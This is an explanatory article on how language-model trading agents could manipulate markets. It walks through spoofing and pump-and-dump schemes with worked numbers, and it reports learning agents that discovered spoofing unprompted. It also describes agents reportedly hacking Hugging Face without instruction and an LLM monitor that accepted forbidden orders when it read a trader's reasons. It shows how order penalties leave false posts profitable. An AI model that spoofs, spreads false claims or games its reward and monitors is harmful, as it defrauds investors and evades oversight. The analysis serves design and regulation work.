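# Trade-based and information-based market manipulation by language-model trading agents

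## Two ways to move a price, and agents that can use both

Market manipulation means pushing the price of an asset, such as a share or currency, away from where it would otherwise be in order to profit from the difference. Manipulators have two ways to do this, both older than computers. They can move the price with their own buy and sell orders, or they can spread a false or misleading claim so that the people who believe it trade and move the price for them.

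Software can now move a price both by trading and by spreading information. A trading agent is a program that decides on and places orders by itself. Many recent ones run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which reads and writes ordinary text. Such an agent can buy a share and then write a post about it.

### Orders and prices

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of the offers to buy and to sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the book for a small company's shares looks like this:

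| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 400 shares at $10.00 | 300 shares at $10.02 |
| 600 shares at $9.97 | 500 shares at $10.05 |

The highest price on the buying side, $10.00, is the bid. The lowest price on the selling side, $10.02, is the ask, and the two-cent difference is the bid-ask spread. Traders who want to trade immediately buy at the ask or sell at the bid, so the spread is roughly the cost of not waiting.

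A large order costs more to fill immediately. A trader who wants 600 shares at once buys all 300 offered at $10.02 and another 300 at $10.05. She pays $6,021, and the lowest ask rises to $10.05. That three-cent rise is her price impact, the change in price caused by her own buying. Impact tends to hurt the trader who causes it. If she immediately sold the 600 shares back into the same book, she would get $10.00 for 400 of them and $9.97 for the rest, a total of $5,994, and lose $27. To profit from pushing a price up, a manipulator therefore has to get somebody else to buy at the higher price.

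### Rewards and policies

Programmers can write a trading agent's rules by hand or let the agent learn them by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward). Its policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. Training gradually changes the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. It aims to find the policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

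For example, the state might be "no shares held, ask at $10.02" and the action "buy 100 shares". An hour later the bid is $10.12, and the agent sells and receives a reward of $10. Training then makes buying in similar states a bit more likely. The reward is $10 whether the price rose because the company reported good earnings or because the agent drove it up. A designer who wants to treat these cases differently has to change the reward. One way is to subtract an order-book penalty from the profit, computed from the agent's orders, cancellations and trades.

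The general-purpose models that retail customers connect to a brokerage account are already trained and get their goal from a written instruction, so they don't each learn to trade from scratch in this way. But The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 supervisory report that poorly tuned reward functions could push agents toward decisions that hurt investors or markets.

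### Three kinds of manipulation

*Stock-Price Manipulation* (Allen and Gale, 1992) divides manipulation into three kinds, and economists often use this classification. Action-based manipulation changes the real or perceived value of an asset through some action other than trading, as when a chief executive bets on a fall in his own company's shares and then shuts a factory. Information-based manipulation uses false information or rumours. In trade-based manipulation, the manipulator only buys and sells. Trade-based manipulation was the puzzling kind, because the speculator has no secret knowledge and tells no lies. Allen and Gale showed that he can still profit if other investors think he might know something.

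A program with a brokerage account and a social-media account usually can't move a price by closing a factory, which leaves trade-based and information-based manipulation. The following examples, one of each, start from the order book above and show how the two differ.

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others see demand or supply that is not real. Suppose an agent owns 300 shares and could sell them at once for $10.00 each. It instead offers them at $10.04, then enters an order to buy 5,000 shares at $9.99, a cent below the best bid, where everyone can see the order but it will probably not trade. Other traders notice a large buyer waiting, expect the price to rise and hurry to buy first. They take the 300 shares on offer at $10.02 and then the agent's 300 at $10.04. The agent cancels its order for 5,000, having made $12 more than it would have from an immediate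 sale. For practical purposes spoofing is trade-based, because everything the agent did went through the exchange as an order, though one could call the large order a sort of lie and argue about which of the three categories it belongs in.

Pump and dump means buying an asset, talking its price up with false or exaggerated claims, then selling. This time the agent buys 600 shares for $6,021, as the hurried trader did. It then posts a false claim from a dozen accounts that a larger company is about to buy the firm for $14 a share. Readers buy, the price climbs, and the agent sells its 600 shares at an average of $11, for $6,600 and a gain of $579. It has not cancelled any orders. The next day the company denies the story and the price falls back to about $10.

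Exchanges hold good evidence on the first kind of scheme. In *Trading networks, abnormal motifs and stock manipulation*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2013) studied a year of records for 43 stocks on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. The records gave the time, price, size and encrypted trader identity for every order, and whether it was a purchase, a sale or a cancellation, which was enough to rebuild the order book and trace each transaction. They looked for three suspicious patterns: a trader who sells to herself (a wash sale, which leaves ownership unchanged), two accounts that pass the same stock back and forth, and one account that trades repeatedly with the same counterparty. Prices tended to rise after suspicious trades that a buyer had initiated. These patterns are only clues, since two accounts can trade with each other repeatedly by coincidence, but an investigator can find them using only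 the exchange's data. The same data would show the pump and dump above as a purchase followed by a profitable sale, but would not include the false post.

Jiang and colleagues also remark that trade-based manipulation is easier to carry out than the other kinds and therefore more common. That may have been a fair guess in 2013, but it deserves less confidence now because, as Wang and Saxena (2026) point out in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a plausible false story costs almost nothing to write. A false story can also move a market without a large trader behind it. They recall that in April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US shares, lost an estimated $136 billion in value.

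### How a trading agent gets a voice

In Wang and Saxena's description, a language-model trading agent receives market data (prices, volumes and indicators computed from them) and text from news, social media and company reports each trading day. It then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, how many shares to trade, and at what prices to exit to take a profit or limit a loss. Their test agent is 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model.

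That output contains no statements, so an agent built to this plan reads a great deal but says nothing publicly. To communicate, it needs further tools, which are outside functions that the model can call by writing out a request. With access to a social-media account, it can post. With e-mail or a chat service, it can message particular people, such as an investor or a journalist. It can also write longer research pieces that argue for or against an asset and send them to subscribers. If other people's agents take part in the same forum or chat, it can reply to them too.

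None of this requires a specialized system. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from a US retail broker, suggests that customers ask their agent to review news, social sentiment and recent prices and build the case for and against a stock. The result is effectively a research note, though only the customer reads it. The model connects to the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model use tools that other companies publish. Because the standard is general, the same assistant can connect to both a brokerage account and a social-media account, and the broker may not know about the second connection.

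### What customers can use in late 2026

Such agents went from research projects to an ordinary retail product within about a year. Inskip (2026) tested 14 brokers for *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, dated 2 November, and found that seven run their own MCP connection that lets an outside agent read a customer's positions and draft or place orders. All seven opened those connections in 2026.

Robinhood launched its version, Agentic Trading, as a beta in May. The agent trades only in a separate account that the customer funds, though it can read all the customer's other Robinhood accounts. Robinhood (2026) reports that over 150,000 customers had opened such accounts by the end of September and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. The second figure presumably includes every look-up of a quote or a balance, so it is a poor measure of how much the agents trade. Robinhood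 announced a built-in agent at the same time. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) implies in its title that this agent was already available, but the company had said only that it was coming "soon". Inskip reported in November that it had still not reached every customer.

How much a human checks depends on the product and its settings. Robinhood's built-in agent asks the customer to approve each trade unless the customer switches that off, but Inskip found that outside agents trade without approval by default. When Interactive Brokers, which serves more active investors, first linked accounts to Claude in June, it stressed that the client approves every trade (Interactive Brokers, 2026). An August copy of its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* still said that no instruction would become an order automatically. On 21 October the company added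 Autonomous Trading, which lets eligible clients authorise a connected AI to submit orders from a walled-off part of the account without approval for each one. According to Inskip, a client must first have approved at least ten AI-drafted trades over two weeks, and the agent may not sell short or trade penny stocks, very cheap shares that pump-and-dump schemes have traditionally favoured.

Public.com, a smaller broker, also lets customers connect outside agents. Its guide, *Using the Public Hosted MCP Server*, reminds customers that a trade placed this way is a real order with real money. The company sells a second product in which the customer approves a strategy once and the agent then runs unattended.

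The controls that Inskip compares apply to orders and money: separate accounts, caps on order size, lists of permitted stocks, and confirmation steps. They are a sensible way to protect the customer from the agent's mistakes, but they don't cover what the agent writes elsewhere. Robinhood states on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the third-party agents its customers connect. The agents also read other people's statements. One of the add-ons that Robinhood announced in September costs $8 a month and tracks emerging stories in social-media chatter across thousands of US stocks.

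Professional trading desks are further behind, by their own account. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in late November that human traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while. The traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, while retail brokers have an interest in predicting the opposite.

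### Has it happened?

A limited search of news from autumn 2026 found no documented case of a trading agent manipulating a real market through its own statements, but such cases may exist. The search did not cover agents that trade crypto-tokens and run their own social-media accounts, which seem a likely source of early cases. An agent that posted under an ordinary-looking name might also not be recognized as an agent.

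The cases that did reach the courts involve people making false claims about AI, not AI making claims about a stock. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes actions that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced in August and September. In one, the SEC alleges that the defendants advertised AI trading signals as 98 percent accurate but had no real trading platform. In another, the trading bots that investors paid to rent did not exist.

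The nearest thing to a precedent is a hack from outside finance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human telling them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall (2026) writes that only that summer he had treated a manipulative strategy designed by no human as a hypothetical. Hall, a securities lawyer, is concerned that the law usually depends on finding a person who formed an intent. He asks whether anything could stand in for scienter, the guilty state of mind that US securities fraud requires, when no person is behind the act. The attack had nothing to do with share prices, so it is evidence that agents can do serious harm unprompted, but not that they will talk up a stock. The evidence for that so far comes from simulated markets in which researchers let agents both place orders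 and communicate.

Designers and exchanges have better data on an agent's orders than on its statements, which matters if the agent can profit from either. Why can a penalty on orders catch a 5,000-share bid that is placed and then cancelled, but not a false takeover rumor? And can anyone write a rule that the agent say only what is true, precisely enough to train on and to check, and enforce it when lying is profitable?

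## How orders and statements each earn a profit

Both kinds of scheme need somebody else to buy at the higher price, and that buyer is harder to find with orders alone.

### The unravelling problem

The hurried trader who bought 600 shares and sold them straight back lost $27. A simple model shows that the same strategy would lose money in other order books too. Suppose that each share bought raises the price by a fixed amount λ and each share sold lowers it by λ. A manipulator who buys q shares at a starting price of p pays about p for the first and p + λq for the last, so his average is p + λq/2. When he sells them, the price falls by the same steps, so he also receives an average of p + λq/2. With p = $10, λ = $0.0001 and q = 2,000, his buying raises the price to $10.20, and he both pays and receives an average of $10.10 a share. The bid-ask spread and fees then leave him with a loss.

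Aggarwal and Wu (2006) call this the unravelling problem in *Stock Market Manipulations*. Some legal scholars thought it made a ban pointless. According to Yadlin's *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* (2001), Fischel and Ross argued in 1991 that real trades barely affect prices, that manipulating by trading loses money on average and so deters itself, and that courts can't easily tell it from investment.

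The manipulator's profit changes if something other than his own orders moves the price by Δ while he holds the shares. He still pays p + λq/2 on average but now receives p + λq/2 + Δ, so he makes qΔ before the spread and fees. To profit in this model, he has to make Δ positive.

A manipulator can sometimes avoid pushing the price back down by selling outside the market he manipulated. In the 1980s the speculator Ivan Boesky agreed to sell his block of Gulf & Western shares back to the company at the next day's closing price, then asked another trader, John Mulheren, to bid the price up. The company had to take the whole block at one price, so Boesky's selling could not lower it. Yadlin puts his gain at $850,000.

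Market rules can have the same effect. Aggarwal and Wu describe an August 2004 trade on MTS, an electronic market for European government bonds that required dealers to keep offering prices within a narrow spread. Citigroup sold €11 billion of bonds in two minutes, then bought back €4 billion before many dealers stopped trading, and netted €15 million.

The model also assumes that price impact is proportional to the number of shares. When it isn't, a round trip can be profitable, and software can learn to trade this way. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) compares two approaches in a simulated market with nonlinear impact. One estimates the impact from a limited sample of past trades and calculates a strategy from the estimates. The other trains a reinforcement-learning agent directly on a sample of the same size. The agent outperformed the calculated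 strategy when the estimates were noisy. Its designers intended it to manipulate, so the result shows more about whether agents can manipulate than whether they tend to. The paper also cites earlier work by Cartea and colleagues on the risk that learning algorithms end up manipulating unintentionally.

### Buyers who might know something

Allen and Gale found that a manipulator can profit without any special contract or rule, because other traders suspect that he knows something. Other traders usually can't tell why somebody has made a large purchase. The buyer may have learned of a coming takeover, or he may know nothing and want to push the price up.

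Suppose the manipulator has bought his 2,000 shares. Each share is worth $12 if the buyer knows of a takeover and $10 if he doesn't, and other traders put the chance that he knows at one in four. They will pay up to 0.25 × $12 + 0.75 × $10 = $10.50. His own buying took the price to $10.20, their buying adds a Δ of $0.30, and he makes $600. If they were certain that he knew nothing, the price would fall back to $10 and he would lose $400. He breaks even when they put the chance at one in ten.

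The other traders are acting reasonably. They lose 50 cents a share when the buyer is a manipulator and gain $1.50 when he is informed, so they break even if the buyer is three times as likely to be a manipulator as to be informed. The manipulator depends on some buyers being informed.

The manipulator also has to sell without revealing what he is doing. This is easier in Aggarwal and Wu's model because trades are anonymous. The informed party, typically a company insider, knows whether the shares will prove valuable. If the news is bad, he may buy anyway, planning to sell at a higher price. Other traders, called "information seekers", know nothing about the company itself and watch prices, volumes and rumours for signs that an insider is buying.

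Aggarwal and Wu find that when manipulators are present, having more people look for information can make prices less accurate, although it would normally be expected to make them more accurate. The information seekers compete for the same shares and bid them up further, which raises the manipulator's profit and makes manipulation more likely. Trading agents that all scan the same prices and rumours seem to fit the description of information seekers well.

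Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases from the SEC's litigation releases of 1990 to 2001, most of them involving small, thinly traded stocks. Prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, and fell afterwards, so these manipulators had overcome the unravelling problem. But the sample contains only people the SEC pursued, and Aggarwal and Wu report that most cases involved rumours or wash sales. The data are therefore decent evidence that manipulators find buyers, but much weaker evidence that they can do so with genuine trades alone.

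### Trend followers and algorithms that plan

Momentum traders, also called positive-feedback traders, buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, without asking what a buyer might know. A manipulator can start a price rise, let these traders extend it, and then sell to them. Aggarwal and Wu cite a study by Khwaja and Mian that used 32 months of daily trades by every broker on Pakistan's stock exchange and found evidence that brokers did this.

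*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) cites an older result by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann that rational speculators may amplify price swings instead of betting against trend followers and steadying the price. It derives the same result for learning agents that trade on an automated market maker, a program that sets prices by formula.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes simulations, run with Winston Dou and Yan Ji, in which algorithms found such a strategy by themselves. The algorithms acted as speculators who receive information about an asset's value. They used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the expected payoff of each action in each state and updates the matching entry after each action.

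The basic version only reacts to past results, but Goldstein and his colleagues also tried a planning version that anticipates how a trade now will change the situation later. When the asset's true value rose, the planning version, unlike the basic one, bought enough to push the price above that value, profited from the trend followers, and closed its positions as the price came back down.

Dou (2026) explains in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* why a group of speculators should find it difficult to keep to a shared plan. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator has a reason to abandon the plan. If no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish anyone who abandoned it. When trend-following was strong, the paper's algorithms overcame both obstacles by converging on rules tied to price thresholds, without exchanging messages.

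Goldstein argues that such experiments are quite credible as a guide to real markets, because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know that it is in a laboratory. The results still may not fully carry over, because the algorithms learned to exploit trend followers that the researchers had put into the simulation, and real ones may be fewer or less predictable. The algorithms were also tables of numbers, not language models. Still, the experiments show that an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to manipulate a market through its orders without anyone suggesting it.

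### Profiting from a statement

A statement can produce Δ more directly, as in a pump and dump. The speaker buys before he publishes, because his statement will raise the price. He does best to buy in small orders, so that his own buying raises the price as little as possible. He later sells to his readers, whose demand absorbs shares that would otherwise have pushed the price down. To profit from a fall, he sells borrowed shares (a short sale), publishes bad news and buys the shares back at a lower price.

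The scheme doesn't take much skill. Jonathan Lebed, a teenager in New Jersey, carried it out 11 times by posting on Yahoo Finance message boards and made $800,000, according to Aggarwal and Wu.

*Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders* (Klumpp, 2006) describes a more elaborate version, in which the speaker has real information and lies about it. Suppose a share trades at $10 and he knows that good news will soon raise it to $12. He could buy now and make $2. Instead, he sells short at $10 and claims to have bad news. The price drops to $9, and he closes the short sale for a gain of $1. He then buys at $9 and makes another $3 when the good news comes out, so his total profit is $4 instead of $2.

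If a speaker has a position, no reputation and only one chance to speak, readers can work out that he has an incentive to mislead them. They should ignore his statement, and then it doesn't move the price. A theory of information-based manipulation has to explain why readers still act on what speakers say.

### Why a liar keeps his readers

*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) bases its explanation on the noise in private information. Even an honest speaker with good sources is sometimes wrong, so when a prediction fails, readers can't tell whether he lied or made a mistake.

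In their model, which Klumpp restates, the speaker receives a signal that the asset's value will be high or low, and the signal is right more often than not. An honest speaker always reports it. An opportunist reports whatever is profitable, but sometimes chooses not to lie in order to protect his reputation. Readers don't know which kind he is and revise their opinion as his predictions prove right or wrong.

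A numerical example shows how slowly they catch on. Suppose the signal is right 80 percent of the time and readers start out 80 percent sure that the speaker is honest. Suppose too that an opportunist reverses his signal half the time. An honest speaker is then wrong in 20 percent of cases and an opportunist in 50 percent (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). After one wrong prediction, Bayes' rule gives

P(honest | wrong) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.26 ≈ 0.62.

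The speaker has lost some credibility but keeps most of it. If the signal were perfect, an honest speaker would never be wrong, so a single wrong statement would reduce the probability that the speaker is honest to zero.

The loss can be put in dollars. Let the share turn out to be worth $8 or $12 with equal probability, so that it trades at $10, and let the speaker own 600 shares when he next announces good news. If readers pay what they expect the share to be worth, then:

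| Speaker's record | Probability that he is honest | Price after his next "good news" | His profit on 600 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions yet | 80% | $10.96 | $576 |
| One wrong | 62% | $10.74 | $443 |
| One wrong, then one right | 72% | $10.86 | $518 |
| One wrong, then two right | 80% | $10.96 | $579 |

Two correct predictions repair the damage from a single wrong one, so a patient opportunist can lie, tell the truth for a while and lie again. The one-half figure is an assumption for the arithmetic; in the model the opportunist chooses how often to lie. Some of his lies also come true, because the signal he reversed was wrong to begin with. In this example that happens with one lie in five, which improves his record. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed where truthfulness is hard to verify.

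Reputation discourages a speaker from lying only if the speaker keeps the same name. A program that can open new accounts may abandon one after every lie, though readers should trust an unknown account less.

In Van Bommel's 2003 model of rumours, as Klumpp and Aggarwal and Wu summarise it, a trader has information but little money, so she buys what shares she can and tells others. Their buying sometimes carries the price past its true value, and she then profits a second time by trading against the overshoot. This works even if she can't lie, though if she can, she gains more by sometimes pretending to be informed. A retail customer's trading agent normally has limited money, so this model fits it better than models of large traders do.

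Other informed speakers can also discourage a trader from lying. Klumpp shows that when many informed traders speak, no single message moves the price much. Each trader then does best to buy on good news and report it truthfully, because the combined reports will move the price toward the true value. But each trader still gains by exaggerating how sure they are, so readers can trust whether the reported news is good or bad and not the trader's stated confidence.

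Barbosa (2008), in *Manipulation and Information Acquisition*, finds a similar effect with a single speaker whose readers have another source of information. That source will probably agree with what the speaker knows, so it would probably contradict a lie. The manipulator even prefers well-informed readers, because they give him a reason to be truthful and his statements then have more influence. In this model, an announcement that may be false leaves prices more accurate than silence would.

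Both results hold only if readers understand the speaker's incentives and discount his statements by the right amount. Lebed's readers evidently did not, since he probably could not have repeated the scheme so often if they had.

### Orders as a form of communication

In the models of Allen and Gale and of Benabou and Laroque, the manipulator profits by changing what other people believe about an asset. Yadlin likewise treats manipulative trading as communication with the market. He argues that even trading done solely to move the price isn't fraud if the signal is real, which rules out wash sales, and the information behind it is genuine.

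Yadlin's leading example is from 1926. General Motors wanted to acquire the car-body maker Fisher Body but thought its shares too expensive, so it planned to sell Fisher shares until the price fell. It dropped the plan on its bankers' advice. Yadlin argues that the selling could have conveyed GM's honest opinion that the shares were overpriced, and more convincingly than a press release. Everyone knew that GM wanted a low price, so investors would have had little reason to believe a statement, whereas selling shares too cheaply would have cost GM money.

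To test whether such trading carries information, Yadlin followed 45 stocks from Israeli manipulation indictments for 18 months. Results for the full sample supported the prosecutors, and investors would have done well to sell at the inflated price. However, the 22 most liquid stocks earned significantly more than comparable shares, which suggests that some manipulators had been right about the value. The evidence for this is thin because two of the dozen indictments covered 35 of the 45 stocks, so the result may reflect the skill of a few money managers.

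Orders and statements differ in cost. In Allen and Gale's scheme, other traders react to the purchase itself, so a manipulator has to buy a noticeable amount to get any Δ, and he loses money if nobody follows. For a speaker, Δ depends on how many people believe the statement and how much they trade. The post costs the same whether he holds 600 shares or 60,000, and it doesn't appear in the order data.

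Orders can be expensive, as a Chinese case that Aggarwal and Wu describe shows. In 1999 and 2000, manipulators of China Venture Capital's stock used about 5.4 billion renminbi and at one time held over half the shares. At that point they also began giving false statements to the media. The price rose from about 10 renminbi to 84 and then collapsed to 15. The principal manipulator made between 110 million and 169 million renminbi, or 2 to 3 percent of the money used, though others involved presumably profited too.

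Public statements also carry risks for a speaker with a reputation to protect. Yadlin gives the example of the investment bank Drexel, which thought that the shares of its client C.O.M.B. were overpriced. Saying so in public would have infuriated the client and put off future ones, so Drexel pushed the price down by trading instead. Making such statements is much less risky for the owner of an account that has no history and can't be traced to them.

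The $136 billion fall after the false Associated Press post shows how far a market can move when readers trust the apparent source. Prices recovered soon after the agency disowned the post. The episode suggests how large Δ can be, but it does not show that anyone profited from it, since the hackers may have wanted only attention and never traded.

An order also differs from a statement in that it can't be true or false. If someone accepts an offer to buy 600 shares at $10.02, the trade takes place. Other traders may draw a wrong conclusion from it, but the order contains no claim about the company. The statement "A larger firm has agreed to pay $14 a share" does contain a claim, which somebody can check.

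Checking a statement isn't always simple. On Monday, 7 April 2025, accounts on the social network X reported that a White House adviser had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs, and news organisations repeated it. US shares, which had been falling hard, jumped within minutes and dropped back when the White House denied the report. The report was false because the adviser hadn't said it, but someone may have misheard an interview rather than planned a trading scheme. On Wednesday Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and anyone who had believed the report and held on to their shares made money.

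## Why a penalty on orders leaves statements free

Designers who want to stop a trading agent from manipulating the market usually start with an order-book penalty. In simulations this works fairly well against spoofing. But it does nothing about false posts, and it can make lying the agent's best remaining option.

### Making spoofing unprofitable

The idea of penalising orders started with fines, which *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled as a higher cost for manipulative orders. The trader in its model moves around a small grid of possible portfolios by placing honest orders, placing manipulative orders or doing nothing. When honest and manipulative orders cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most positions on the grid. Once the cost of every manipulative order rose from 1 to 4.53, only honest orders were worth placing. The trader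 still sometimes spoofed when spoofing succeeded only one time in ten, so lowering its chance of success was not enough to stop it. The paper mentions that traders can also manipulate by spreading false information, but the trader in its model cannot.

*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, a 2020 preprint by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, models a trader who has shares to sell and weighs the profit from spoofing against the expected fine. It uses Nasdaq data to simulate the sale of 9,000 Intel shares in five minutes. With no fine, spoofing earned the trader about $3,600 extra and left the price about 52 cents higher than it would otherwise have been. As the expected fine rose, the trader spoofed less, and a large enough fine stopped the spoofing altogether.

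Both models specify in advance which orders are manipulative. That is harder with an agent that learns its own strategy, because each order in a spoofing scheme is harmless by itself. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, therefore trained a detector to recognise sequences of orders that look like spoofing. He programmed a spoofer and ran it on a simulated exchange with about a thousand other traders, ten of whom predicted short-term price moves from the order book. He cut each trader's activity into runs of 20 actions and trained a neural network to pick out the spoofer's runs. The network gives each run a score Θ between 0 (looks normal) and 1 (looks like spoofing). Its only necessary inputs are whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or to sell. Adding prices and quantities did not improve it.

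Byrd next replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small penalty for every request it sent to the exchange, and he fixed the number of shares it could hold so that it couldn't earn more just by taking larger positions. One version, which could only buy, sell or wait, made a modest profit, and its detector score stayed at practically zero. Another version could also place orders slightly below the current price and cancel them, and it learned to spoof although Byrd had rewarded it only for profit.

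He then tried two ways of using the detector to discourage this. The first reduces the reward r for closing a profitable position:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ).

A $100 profit with a score of 0.9 therefore counts as $10. The second method leaves the reward unchanged and makes the agent less likely to choose any action that would make its last 20 actions look like spoofing.

| Agent | Average detector score | Average daily profit |
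|---|---|---|
| Can't cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 |
| Can cancel, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Can cancel, reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 |
| Can cancel, discouraged actions | 0.043 | $21,871 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents learned to make good profits without spoofing. The detector scores support him, but the guided agents' profits are suspiciously high, at roughly forty times those of the honest agents. The traders who relied on the order book also still lost about $85,000 on average, compared with less than $2,000 when the agent couldn't cancel orders. The guided agents may have found a legitimate strategy that needs cancellations, or a form of manipulation that doesn't resemble the programmed spoofer. Byrd defines spoofing as a high detector score, so the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. He acknowledges that the guidance "can only inhibit behavior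 that it recognizes".

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a later proposal for supervising AI in finance, summarises the result as showing that an agent told simply to maximise profit could discover spoofing as long as it had the tools to place and cancel limit orders. These orders wait in the book at a stated price. A social-media account is another tool, and Byrd's detector has no input for what an agent does with it.

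### The statement drops out of the penalty

An agent that can post makes two choices at each step: its orders, o, and its statement, m, which may be silence. Suppose its designer sets the reward to

R(o, m) = P(o, m) − w × C(o).

Here P is the trading profit, C is the order-book penalty, and w is the weight the designer gives the penalty. Profit depends on both the orders and the statements, but the penalty depends only on the orders.

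Now compare a false post with silence, keeping the orders the same. The difference in reward is

R(o, false post) − R(o, silence) = P(o, false post) − P(o, silence).

The term w × C(o) appears in both rewards, so it cancels. Lying adds the same amount to the agent's reward whether w is 1 or 1,000,000. A very large w makes the agent avoid all orders that carry a penalty, but the agent can still combine a false post with an ordinary purchase and sale.

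Byrd's formula multiplies the profit instead of subtracting from it, so an agent that lies while spoofing also loses part of the profit from the lie. If its orders look normal, Θ is zero and the agent keeps the whole profit.

In a real market, orders and statements aren't completely separate. A post may persuade readers to accept an offer that the agent would otherwise have cancelled, which changes the agent's trading record. This would usually lower a penalty on cancellations, so it doesn't help the designer. The agent's words can also matter if a language model checks the orders. In *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable judged whether another model's orders broke the rules. It accepted more of the forbidden orders when it could read the trader's reasons for them, though explicitly telling it to check reduced the problem.

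Researchers still mostly define manipulation by orders and trades. Luo and colleagues test whether language models can recognise five kinds of manipulation, including pump and dump. The models receive times, trader identities, prices, quantities and order status. Their benchmark treats pump and dump as coordinated buying followed by coordinated selling, and includes no false claims.

The reward in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* is similar. It takes the return on the agent's position minus a cost for changing the position, divides the result by recent volatility, and subtracts a weighted penalty for holding the asset during a crash. The paper represents a manipulator as an agent that receives a bonus for trading rapidly, a description that would hardly fit an agent that buys once, posts a lie and sells once.

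### The 1,000-share example

Suppose an agent may hold up to 1,000 shares, and buying and later selling them costs $0.02 a share in spread and fees. Its own price impact cancels out, as in the simple model of the unravelling problem. Fake orders for 5,000 shares would raise its sale price by $0.20, a false post would raise it by $0.15, and using both would raise it by $0.35.

The designer now subtracts $0.05 for every share in a cancelled order, which makes the penalty for the fake orders $250.

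| What the agent does | Rise in sale price | Profit | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys and sells only | $0 | −$20 | $0 | −$20 |
| Adds fake orders | $0.20 | $180 | $250 | −$70 |
| Adds a false post | $0.15 | $130 | $0 | $130 |
| Adds both | $0.35 | $330 | $250 | $80 |

The agent earns the most by combining the false post with fake orders when there is no penalty, but with the penalty it does better to post the lie alone. Any penalty above $0.04 a share has this effect, because the fake orders involve 5,000 shares and add $200 to the agent's profit. Raising the penalty to $0.10 a share would cut the reward for using both methods to −$170, while the post alone would still earn $130.

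With the penalty, the number of shares in fake orders fell from 5,000 to zero, but the price distortion fell only from $0.35 to $0.15, and the people who bought the agent's 1,000 shares still paid $150 too much in total. Anyone who monitored only the orders would therefore wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked perfectly. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that an absence of alerts doesn't establish that an agent complies. In the paper's simulations, a set of order limits also reduced a legitimate market-making agent's completed trades by about 15 percent.

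In this example the agent would have lied even without the penalty. With slightly different numbers, the penalty causes the lie. Suppose the two methods partly duplicate each other, so together they raise the price by only $0.25, and each false post costs the agent $60 in lost credibility. Without a penalty, fake orders alone earn $180, both methods together earn $170 and the post alone earns $70, so the agent spoofs and doesn't lie. The $250 penalty reduces the first two figures to −$70 and −$80, so the agent stops spoofing and starts lying, because the post alone still earns $70.

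How often this would happen depends on how well posts substitute for fake orders. The simulations of order penalties can't show that because their agents can't post. A designer who adds such a penalty to an agent with a social-media account should at least check whether its posts change.

### Limits on the trades that cash in a lie

An agent earns nothing from a false post unless it also trades, and the exchange records those trades. One might therefore hope to control lying by limiting or charging for trades, without reading the posts.

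Such measures do reduce the profit from a lie. The difficulty is that they reduce the profit from good research in the same way. Suppose a second agent also buys 1,000 shares, then publishes a true and previously unnoticed fact about the company. The price rises by $0.15, this time because the company really is worth more, and the agent sells. A third agent does the same with a less important fact that raises the price by $0.06. Three common controls would affect them as follows, if each agent trades the number of shares that suits it best:

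| Control | False post, $0.15 | True finding, $0.15 | True finding, $0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $130 | $130 | $40 |
| Position cap of 500 shares | $65 | $65 | $20 |
| Extra trading cost of $0.05 a share | $80 | $80 | $0 (no trade) |
| Charge that rises with the square of trade size | $80 | $80 | $8 |

Halving the position cap halves the profit from lying, and a 100-share cap would leave the liar with $13. A tight enough cap makes lying unprofitable if it costs the agent something, as in the $60 variation. If an anonymous post costs nothing, lying is profitable at any cap above zero. The cap does little to protect readers, because the false post still raises the price by $0.15 and they can buy at that price from other shareholders. In a simulation in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), an agent profited by controlling the tone of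 its posts despite a 1,000-share limit.

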